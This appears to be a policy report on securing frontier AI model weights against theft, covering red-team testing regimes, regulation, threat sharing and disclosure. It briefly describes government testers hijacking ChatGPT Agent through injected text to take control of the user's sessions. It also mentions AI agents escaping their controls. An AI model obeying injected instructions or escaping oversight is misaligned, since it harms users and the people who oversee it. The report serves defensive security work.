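The loss to everyone else is the hardest number to estimate. A thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best one available as a free download. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes freely downloadable models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as uncomfortably close to the American frontier. If a theft would therefore cost outsiders only $1.5 billion, the measure in the example would just break even, and there would be little reason to force the company to buy it. The case is much stronger for a model that is unusually good at hacking,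 because a lead of even a few months could let a criminal gang do a lot of damage.

### Four options for the United States

Mitch and colleagues compared American security rules for nuclear plants, chemical sites, the power grid, health records and other sensitive assets, and interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and computer security. They set out four options, which differ in how outsiders would check a company's defences.

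| Option | Who must take part | Outside checks | Security | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards set by law | All developers of high-risk models | Inspections, audits and government penetration tests | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want federal customers | Regular scans and outside audits | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certificate | Developers that choose to join | Regular scans and outside audits | Medium to low | Low |
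| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Optional government tests | Low | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements. The researchers could not establish which existing schemes had produced the best security, because there is little public data on how well the regulated companies are protected.

The older schemes show how outside checks can fail. Companies that process card payments must pass security scans, but independent evaluations found that some scanners missed known flaws, so companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. The office that enforces American health-privacy rules lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023 while complaints rose, and a government watchdog found its audits too narrow. Computer security guidance for chemical sites went more than a decade without an update.

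An AI company could likewise be certified without being secure. Auditors may confirm that it has a written password policy but never learn that a contractor can access its newest model. A regulator can reduce this risk by testing the auditors. It could have a few of the company's managers plant weaknesses before an audit, without telling the auditor, and stop accepting audits from firms that repeatedly miss them.

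Voluntary standards have problems too. The power industry ran its own scheme for years, but some companies did not fully follow it. The industry body asked Congress for help, and a 2005 law gave it the power to penalise companies that did not comply.

### Testing a model is different from testing the company

The US government greatly expanded its testing of AI models in 2026. These tests mainly measure what an attacker could do with a model, and provide little evidence about whether an attacker could steal it.

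The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, does much of this testing. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to examine their models before release, adding to earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* (Gold, 2026) reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that companies also give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards, and that the new agreements allow testing in classified environments.

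CAISI came closer to ordinary security testing in July 2025, when it examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. OpenAI had given the team early access, so it already partly understood the system's design. The team found two new software flaws but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. It then bypassed those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker feeds an AI agent text that makes it follow the attacker's instructions.

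OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) reports that the full attack chain worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computers the agent could use in that session and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The team's mix of skills mattered because someone who knew only conventional software might have found two apparently harmless flaws and stopped there, while someone who studied only the model might not have found them.

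Even so, this was a test of a product, and OpenAI's account doesn't describe any attempt to get from ChatGPT Agent to the company's code or model weights.

President Trump set up the newer voluntary programme through an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order gives a large role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects classified American networks. Agencies develop a classified way to measure how well models can hack, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence.

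One of the order's stated aims is to protect American intellectual property from theft, but its section on improving defences deals with federal systems and with infrastructure such as rural hospitals and community banks. The section does not direct anyone to test an AI developer's own network.

In August 2026 the administration presented leading companies with a framework for the programme, but it does not plan to publish the framework. Nolan reports that submitted models are to stay in high-security environments during the review, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access. This should make a model harder to steal for a few weeks. But companies are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready for release, so the rule would not protect the weights during the months of training or after the review ends.

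It isn't clear how far the programme has got. In late August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). According to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026), the NSA might use a service that the company hosts, run the model in an environment that the government controls, or use it to test the security of the government's own classified networks. A copy in a government environment would give thieves another place to look for the weights, and the company would depend on the government's security as well as its own.

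None of these programmes, as far as their public descriptions go, involves attacking an AI company's own network.

### What a government red team could add

American agencies already have teams that could test AI companies' security. CISA offers free tests to some private organisations, and the NSA offers penetration tests to defence contractors. Mitch and colleagues recommend extending these tests to leading AI companies.

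A government team can use classified reports to copy the methods of Chinese or Russian hackers more closely than a private firm could. It can also run longer operations. In a survey of commercial providers' websites, a typical engagement lasted two to three months, while CISA's operation inside a federal organisation lasted about eight. If several companies agree, the government can publish the weaknesses they share without naming the companies.

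The main practical obstacle is a shortage of staff. Military red teams already struggle to recruit and keep people, and CISA's team shrank after the government's efficiency reviews in early 2025. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told CNN that CAISI has far fewer technical staff and less computing power than the companies whose models it tests.

AI companies may also be reluctant to let the government test their security, because they have trade secrets and customers' data to protect and a bad result might bring new regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a *purple team* exercise, in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders. This would be a sensible way to build trust, but it would not test whether the defenders can detect an attack.

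The NSA has a further conflict of interest because it breaks into foreign networks. A flaw it found in an AI company's office software might work just as well against a foreign ministry that uses the same product, which would give the agency a reason to delay telling the software's maker. (American agencies have a separate procedure for deciding which flaws to reveal.) Before a test begins, a company could insist on receiving every finding immediately and being free to pass it to the maker.

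An intelligence agency's red team might also reach private conversations that the agency would normally need legal authority to read. The company could keep real customers' data out of the test and plant invented conversations for the team to find. It could also ask a civilian agency to run the test. Congresswoman Lori Trahan, who wants civilian oversight of advanced AI, told Fortune that it should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus". She was talking about the government's review of models, but her objection applies even more strongly to an intelligence agency working inside a company's network.

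### How financial regulators test banks

Financial regulators require realistic test attacks but do not carry them out themselves. The exercises, which they call *threat-led penetration testing*, are red-team attacks on live systems, based on intelligence about real attackers.

The Bank of England started its scheme, CBEST, in 2014. A test goes roughly like this:

1. The regulators choose a firm that matters to the wider financial system. The firm sets up a small control group, and the rest of its staff, including the defenders, are not told.
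2. The control group and the regulators agree on the services to protect, such as payments, and the systems behind them.
3. An accredited intelligence provider works out who would want to attack those services and how. It also looks for information that would help an attacker, such as passwords from old leaks.
4. Accredited testers turn this into realistic scenarios and try them on the live systems. The control group can stop them if something goes wrong.
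5. The testers report what they reached and what the defenders noticed. The firm writes a plan for repairs, and its supervisors follow its progress.

Separating the intelligence work from the attack makes it harder for testers to choose scenarios that suit their skills. CBEST also has no pass mark, so firms have less reason to want an easy test.

The European Central Bank published a similar method, TIBER-EU, in 2018, which national authorities could choose to adopt. With a common method, a bank working in several countries can have one test recognised in all of them, instead of having several teams attack the same systems. If the testers get stuck, the control group can give them a *leg-up*, such as a working account, so that they can still test the defences further in.

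Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has legally required such tests at some financial firms. Authorities select the firms whose failure would do the most damage, such as the largest banks, and each must normally arrange a test at least every three years. The test must cover critical functions on live systems, and the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks.

The largest banks must hire outside testers. Other firms may use their own staff if the authority approves, but they must use an outside intelligence provider and hire outside testers for every third test. After the test, the attackers and defenders review the attack together. The firm then gives the authority a summary and a repair plan listing the cause of each weakness, who will fix it and by when. The authority certifies that the test met the rules, but does not certify that the firm is secure.

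### What would carry over to AI companies

Most of this procedure would work at an AI company with few changes. The control group would have the same job as the trusted agents in any red-team exercise. The critical functions would be the storage of model weights, the code that trains new models and the systems that store conversations. The testers could try to steal a decoy file of weights.

The model also eases the shortage of government testers, because the firm pays private ones and the regulator needs only enough experts to judge their plans and reports. If each test took ten testers (an invented number) eight months, testing six leading AI companies every three years would take about 13 person-years a year, and testing them all annually would take 40. That is a lot of work for an agency that is losing staff, but not for companies of this size.

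Three years between tests would be too long for AI companies, because a company can replace much of its technology in that time and a new model can make old flaws easier to exploit, as Hacktron found when it switched to Claude Opus 5. Yearly tests would fit the industry better, with an extra one after a major change to the systems that hold the model weights.

The intelligence stage would be harder for AI companies than for banks. Criminals have robbed banks online for decades, so a private intelligence provider has many cases to study. There is no comparable record of model weight theft for it to draw on, and much of what is known about foreign interest in weights is probably classified. Government agencies could help by briefing the provider's cleared staff, even if they took no part in the attack.

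DORA's approach to suppliers might be the most useful part to copy. A bank's test can include the outside companies that support its critical functions, and several banks may arrange a joint test of a supplier they share. Both break-ins by outside researchers in 2026 went through suppliers' software. If a regulator required AI companies to include important suppliers in their tests, suppliers would find it harder to refuse, and one careful joint test could replace six separate ones. DORA could also bring an AI company into a bank's test, but only for the service that the bank uses.

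AI companies would find it harder than financial firms to stay anonymous in a published review. The latest CBEST review pooled 13 assessments, but a review of six AI companies might let an informed reader guess which one had a badly protected code repository. The regulator could publish less detail, or delay publication until the companies had fixed the weaknesses.

A government testing program would also need some power over companies that ignore the results. Bank supervisors have considerable power because banks need permission to operate. AI developers in the United States don't, so either Congress would have to pass a law or federal agencies would have to make testing a condition of buying from a company. Setting a purchasing condition would be quicker, but a company could avoid the tests by giving up federal business.

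The choice of tester would be politically sensitive. Cathedral has federal contracts and a partnership with OpenAI, while the government has had disputes with Anthropic. In June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the NSA had lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model during one of these disputes. If officials had hired Cathedral to test both companies, a harsh report on Anthropic would have looked like revenge and a mild one on OpenAI like a favour, even if both were accurate.

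The companies also have reasons to please the government. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that technology companies were pitching ideas to keep their federal contracts. It also reported that lawmakers attacked the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

A technical body could accredit perhaps a dozen testing firms against published criteria, and the AI company would choose one that had not recently worked for a close rival. The regulator would still approve the scope of each test, so the company could not hire a friendly firm to examine a system that nobody wants to attack. A company that thought a report was unfair could ask a second accredited firm to repeat the disputed steps.

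### What present rules require

No rule now in force puts AI companies through anything as demanding as DORA's tests. Several do touch on their security.

| Rule | Legal force | Covers the company's own security? | Requires a test attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The Act is binding; companies choose whether to sign the code | Yes, for models and the places that house them | The code includes red-teaming among its measures, but the company arranges it |
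| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary | Only indirectly | No |
| California's law on frontier AI | Binding | Yes, for model weights | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Yes, in much the same way | No |
| California's privacy audits | Binding, with the first reports due in 2028 | Yes, for personal data | No, but auditors review the company's testing |

The EU's rules go furthest. Under the AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. One way to comply is to follow the code of practice. A company that signs the code states which attackers its defences should stop, which must include insiders and outside criminals, and then adopts suitable protections. The code lists ways to check these protections, including outside reviews, red-teaming and bug bounties.

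The company has a duty to protect its systems, and the Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the company may replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same aim, and it chooses its own testers. It could therefore meet the code with a test much less demanding than a bank's. Meta refused to sign the code, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in another way.

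Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord in September 2026, promising internal controls, audits and supervision by their boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its language on cybersecurity and access to technical systems concerns hacking by the companies' own models, not attacks on the companies. The text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) commits the companies to monitoring what their models can do and ensuring that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

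A network that stops a model from getting out can also stop a thief from sending its weights out, so an auditor who checked those barriers thoroughly would learn something about the company's security. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or a single testing method, so the companies can decide how much the auditor checks.

American state laws mostly rely on public disclosure. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they keep others from stealing or altering unreleased model weights. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a fiftieth of the annual cost of the security measure in the example above. New York's RAISE Act closely follows the California law.

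Neither law requires a company to hire someone to attack its defences. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would at least have required a yearly independent audit of whether developers were meeting its safety and security duties, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

California's privacy rules require businesses that handle large amounts of personal data to have a security audit every year. For those with revenue above $100 million, the first report is due by April 2028. The auditor may be an employee if they are independent of the security staff. The audit must cover penetration tests and bug bounties where relevant. OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly hold enough personal data for the requirement to apply. But model weights are not a customer's personal data in the ordinary sense, so a company could get a good report for protecting private chats even if an intruder could easily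 copy its newest model.

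## Sharing threat intelligence, flaws and incidents with governments

Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that an AI company could not learn by testing itself, and they send companies *threat intelligence*, or warnings about who is attacking and how. People who find flaws in shared software tell its maker, sometimes through a government body that alerts other users. AI companies see attacks on their own systems that no agency can see, and they report incidents, such as break-ins, to the authorities.

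In the United States, most of this sharing is voluntary, and companies rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for legal protection. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that the act shields them from liability when they share details of attacks and defences or monitor their networks. It also protects such cooperation from antitrust law. Without the act, some monitoring might break wiretapping rules, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

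The act lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, according to The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026). Congress has since renewed it for months at a time, most recently until 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House has passed an extension to 2035 as part of a defence bill. But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, says a long renewal must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). A company's lawyers will hesitate to approve a permanent arrangement under a law that could expire within weeks.

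### Warnings from agencies to companies

An agency can warn one company privately or publish an advisory for everyone. A private warning can be more specific, but if the details are classified, only staff with a security clearance may see them. Either may list the internet addresses attackers use, the files they leave behind and their preferred methods.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other companies of using distillation to copy restricted abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation, a common and often legitimate technique, means training one model on the answers of another. The companies allegedly extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's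 knowledge.

The companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers and used a grey market of proxies, called "transfer stations", to hide where requests came from. None of this required breaking into a server. A bug bounty or a red team would do little to stop it, because the model is answering questions as intended.

The advisory dates the campaigns from at least late 2024, so the public warning came nearly two years after they began, though the agencies may have warned companies privately before then. It doesn't include the evidence behind its claim about the Chinese government. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), the advisory's signs of distillation include round-the-clock use and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limits. The agencies suggest giving suspected distillers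 less useful answers or quietly switching them to a weaker model.

Quietly giving suspected distillers worse answers could hurt many honest customers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a company's million accounts belong to distillers, and a test catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 1 per cent of the others. It will flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. About 11 in 12 of the people getting worse answers would have done nothing wrong, and they would not know why it was happening. A company should therefore ask for better proof of identity first, and alter answers only when several signs point the same way.

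The agencies also want AI companies to share information with each other. A distiller that needs 40 million tokens a day can take 8 million from each of five companies without triggering an alarm set at 10 million. The companies would notice the pattern only if they could match a payment card or proxy address across their records.

In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for a centre for this kind of exchange, the AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reports that the plan assigned it to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office. In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen said talks were continuing and he knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The centre does not appear to have opened since.

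IT-ISAC's *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues for using existing centres. IT-ISAC is one of them, so it has an interest in that outcome, but its members already have a working channel. An existing centre could start a closed group for the half-dozen companies with the most valuable models, and the government could still build a separate centre later.

Companies have endorsed sharing more readily than they have promised to do it. In August 2026, more than 100 firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter asking security and technology vendors to share threat intelligence. The letter contained no deadlines or spending pledges (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to scale*).

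### How news of a flaw travels

Most publicly known software flaws have a CVE number, made up of a year and a serial number, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software. MITRE runs the system with money from CISA, and hundreds of organisations, many of them software makers, can assign numbers. Companies can use the numbers to automatically compare a list of known flaws with a list of the software they run. The lack of a CVE number may be why Debian was so slow to update the image library that Hacktron attacked.

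Funding for the CVE program, which assigns numbers to publicly known software flaws, came within a day of running out in April 2025 before CISA extended the contract. Companies whose software runs only on their own servers often don't number its flaws, because customers have no update to install. Those customers may never learn that a flaw exposed their data.

CISA coordinates the response when a flaw affects several makers or when a maker won't answer. Its main tool is VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University where finders and makers can discuss a flaw before it is made public. The executive order that set up voluntary government testing of models also led to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for flaws found with AI. CISA runs it with the Treasury and the Pentagon. According to Mondaq, Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and discloses flaws through VINCE, but CISA still wants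 people to send ordinary reports straight to VINCE. Gold Eagle is also meant to stop AI developers and operators of essential services from duplicating each other's work, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

AI companies follow their own policies when they find flaws in other people's software. At OpenAI, a security engineer checks each report before the company sends it privately to the software's maker. Staff also check whether OpenAI uses the affected software, so it can protect itself before other customers know about the flaw. OpenAI normally publishes only with the maker's consent, but it may publish without it if attackers are using the flaw or the maker fails to act. It can also inform CISA or similar bodies abroad without the maker's consent.

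OpenAI commits to no fixed timetable for disclosing flaws, unlike Anthropic, which has a new 30-day limit. A flexible date helps when a flaw is hard to repair, but a fixed one is better for other users because a slow software maker cannot keep the flaw from them indefinitely.

### One flaw, five AI companies

Suppose five AI companies keep customer records in the same commercial program, and a flaw in the program lets an outsider read those records. One company's red team finds the flaw on a Monday.

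1. On Monday the company disconnects the program from its internal data. This makes the company safer without telling attackers anything.
2. On Tuesday it reports the flaw to the maker. The other four companies still know nothing.
3. Over the next week the maker confirms the flaw, reserves a CVE number and writes a fix. If the flaw is in a component that other products share, the maker can ask CISA or Carnegie Mellon to help find them.
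4. The following Wednesday the fix is ready. If the program runs on the maker's servers, a single update protects all five companies. If customers run it themselves, the maker publishes the patch and each company has to install it.

Privately warning all its customers in the first week would increase the maker's risk of a leak, because each extra recipient could pass the information on. If each recipient has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it, telling five companies carries a risk of about 10 per cent, and telling 50 about 64 per cent. The maker could reasonably give an early warning to the few customers with the most to lose, along with a way to protect themselves that doesn't explain the flaw.

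No American agency has general power to order the maker to repair the program or the AI companies to install the patch. CISA can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, but it can only urge private companies to act. A large customer may have more influence through its contract, particularly if it can threaten not to renew.

Now suppose the first company publishes its fix on Wednesday of the first week, with a demonstration of the attack. In the first half of 2026, attackers picked up 88 per cent of newly public demonstrations within 48 hours, according to figures Riley cites from the security firm CrowdStrike. They would probably have this one by Friday, five days before the other four companies had a patch. Even a code change without a demonstration can reveal the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old code with the new. Early publication makes sense if attackers are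 already using the flaw, because the other users then need to switch the program off at once.

### Reports of incidents to the authorities

Some incident reports are now compulsory, but the rules differ in what they treat as an incident.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A product flaw that attackers are using | Warning within 24 hours, details within 72, final report 14 days after a fix is available | In force since 11 September 2026 |
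| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A severe incident affecting a product's security | The same first two steps, with a final report a month after the second | In force since 11 September 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | A serious security breach involving a model, including theft of its weights | 5 days | Applies to companies that sign |
| California's law on frontier AI | Among other events, theft of weights that leads to death or injury | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
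| US critical infrastructure law of 2022 | Significant incidents at important operators | 72 hours | Not in force in early 2026, when the final rules were due in May |

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer files its report through a single website and chooses which national incident response team receives it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally gets a copy at the same time, and the national team alerts other countries where the product is on sale. In exceptional circumstances, ENISA at first sees only part of the report (Help Net Security, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). Reports are due within 24 hours, and a manufacturer that picks the wrong national team may have to file again. The act says that reporting does not in itself increase a company's liability.

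The act covers only part of an AI company's work. Software that people use only through a browser is not a covered product, according to Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*. A programming tool that customers install would probably qualify, while a chatbot on a website might not. Companies also don't have to report a flaw that nobody has maliciously exploited, according to Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report*, so an ordinary red-team finding stays private. The theft of a model's weights might also fall outside the act if it didn't affect the security of any product.

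If a foreign state stole the weights of a company's best model, California's law would not require the company to report the theft until somebody was hurt. By then the authorities would have lost their best chance to trace the copy or warn likely victims. The EU code's five-day deadline is much more useful, but it applies only to companies that sign the code.

US federal rules on AI incident reporting were still unsettled in November 2026. President Trump's AI task force discussed national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents, and ways for infrastructure operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. CNA notes that OpenAI and other firms were weeks or months late in disclosing several incidents in which AI agents escaped their controls, and sometimes disclosed them only after independent researchers had found them. Voluntary reporting is unlikely to work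 better for the theft of model weights, which would embarrass a company at least as much.

*The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a proposal to give AI that status, with CISA as the lead agency. The designation would give AI companies access to federal services and tools, but would not by itself require them to report anything.

### What Congress asked for

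On 30 September 2026 a congressional request sought data on attempts to steal model weights. The data could help fill a large gap in the evidence, because security levels and estimates of state interest rest mostly on expert opinion. Answering is voluntary unless a committee issues a subpoena.

A count of reported attempts would be misleading because companies differ in how many they detect. A company that faces 50 attempts and detects 80 per cent of them reports 40, while one that faces 100 and detects 10 per cent reports 10. The second company would look four times safer despite facing twice as many attempts and missing 90 of them. Companies would also need a common definition of an attempt, because one might count every suspicious email to an engineer and another only intrusions that reached a server storing model weights.

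Congress would learn more by asking how far each intruder got, how long the company took to notice, and whether its own staff or an outsider raised the alarm. It could also ask for the results of trial thefts by red teams. Those would show what share of attempts the company tends to miss, which is needed to interpret the count.

### Would the agencies keep flaws for themselves?

The American government uses the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process*, whose charter the White House published in 2017, to decide whether to reveal a flaw or keep it for its own hackers. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the maker submits it to a board of officials from the intelligence services, the military, law enforcement and civilian departments such as Commerce. The NSA acts as the board's secretariat. The board weighs the flaw's value for spying or investigations against how many people use the software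 and how likely others are to find the flaw. It can tell the maker, or keep the flaw secret and reconsider later.

The process has a loophole for flaws that the government obtained under an agreement forbidding disclosure. Its results are also hard to assess, because an official report gave the number of flaws the government disclosed in 2023 (39) but not the number it kept.

Keeping software flaws secret has caused serious harm. The NSA knew of one in Microsoft Windows for years without telling Microsoft. After somebody stole the agency's attack tools and published them in 2017, criminals used the flaw in WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. Microsoft had released a patch two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it.

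AI weakens the argument for secrecy. If the chance that somebody else finds a flaw in any one year is *r*, the chance that they find it within *n* years is:

1 − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If someone else has a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw each year, the chance that they find it within five years is 41 per cent. If AI tools raise the yearly chance to 50 per cent, the chance within two years is 75 per cent. A government that keeps such a flaw secret is increasingly likely to leave its own companies open to an attack that others also know about.

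Even if government policy doesn't change, AI companies can report every flaw to the maker of the affected product before or at the same time as they tell an agency, and keep a dated record. The agency could still exploit the flaw until users install the patch, but it could not keep the maker from learning about it. This precaution is worth taking with Gold Eagle because the Pentagon, which includes the NSA, helps run it.

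### The risk of a central store

A list of unrepaired flaws in important software would be among the most useful things a spy could steal. In 2015 Mozilla disclosed that an intruder had used a stolen password to read confidential reports in Firefox's bug tracker, and had probably used one of the reported flaws to attack Firefox users. In early 2024 intruders got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security assessments, although CISA found no sign that they had copied anything.

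The size of the prize depends on how quickly makers repair flaws:

unrepaired flaws in the store = new flaws per day × average days to repair

If a store of unfixed flaws receives 100 a day and each takes 30 days to repair, it holds about 3,000 at a time. If repairs take a week, it holds about 700. Gold Eagle is therefore safer if it speeds up repairs, and more dangerous if AI tools send it flaws faster than makers can fix them.

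A clearinghouse can also do much of its work without holding the most sensitive details. To spot a duplicate, it usually needs only the component's name, its version and the rough location of the flaw. The finder and the component's maker could keep the working attack to themselves. This would slow down anyone who stole the list, though they could still use an AI tool to search the listed places for the flaws.

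### Lawsuits and customers abroad

Some companies have been wary of giving the government sensitive information. When the White House's cyber office sent questions to technology firms, including AI companies, some hesitated to answer, according to TechTarget's *News brief*.

The 2015 act reduces the legal risk but may not cover everything the agencies now want companies to share. Its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes actions that only break a consumer product's terms of service. A distiller who paid for subscriptions and asked a lot of questions might fall within that exception, so a company that shared the distiller's account records could lose the act's protection. If the distiller also used false identities and hid their location, the behaviour would be easier to treat as a threat. Congress could settle the question when it renews the act, since the House bill already adds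 definitions for AI.

A foreign customer, such as a German manufacturer that discusses its designs with an American chatbot, won't want the company to pass anything to the NSA. The company can share attackers' addresses and methods without sharing customers' conversations, and the act already requires it to remove personal information unrelated to the threat. It could also publish how often it shares information, what kind it shares and with which agencies. These steps won't satisfy a customer who thinks American law could force the company to hand over more. But customers may lose just as much confidence in a company that ignored a warning and let a foreign intelligence service read their conversations.

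Closer sharing also benefits the government. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites an attack in which an AI system did most of the work and the hackers only supervised. Anthropic detected the attack through its own monitoring, which gave the company information that an agency could not easily have gathered.

### When agencies are left out

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed sources, that CISA had no access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, even though the NSA was using the model and Anthropic had given it to more than 40 organisations. It also reported that Anthropic said it had briefed CISA on the model's abilities. CISA got full access in June, according to unnamed sources, but the White House had not yet told it how to use the model (Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026)).

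So for about two months CISA, which helps hospitals and power plants defend themselves, lacked a tool that an agency with an offensive role already had. In November CISA was also missing from public discussions of the White House's AI task force. Experts quoted in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA.

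This is partly a problem of capacity. Axios reported that CISA had lost more than a third of its staff, so it may not be able to act on everything it receives. CISA still helps run Gold Eagle, and in July it created new councils for exchanging information with infrastructure operators (Edwards (2026), in *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*).

An AI company can't give CISA more staff, but it can avoid making the imbalance worse. Its agreements with the government could require that whenever it gives an intelligence agency early access to a model that is good at finding flaws, it gives a civilian defence agency access on the same day. Companies also have a legal reason to keep CISA involved, because the 2015 act's protection from lawsuits generally requires them to send threat information through the channel that Homeland Security runs. A company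 that emailed the NSA instead might not be protected.
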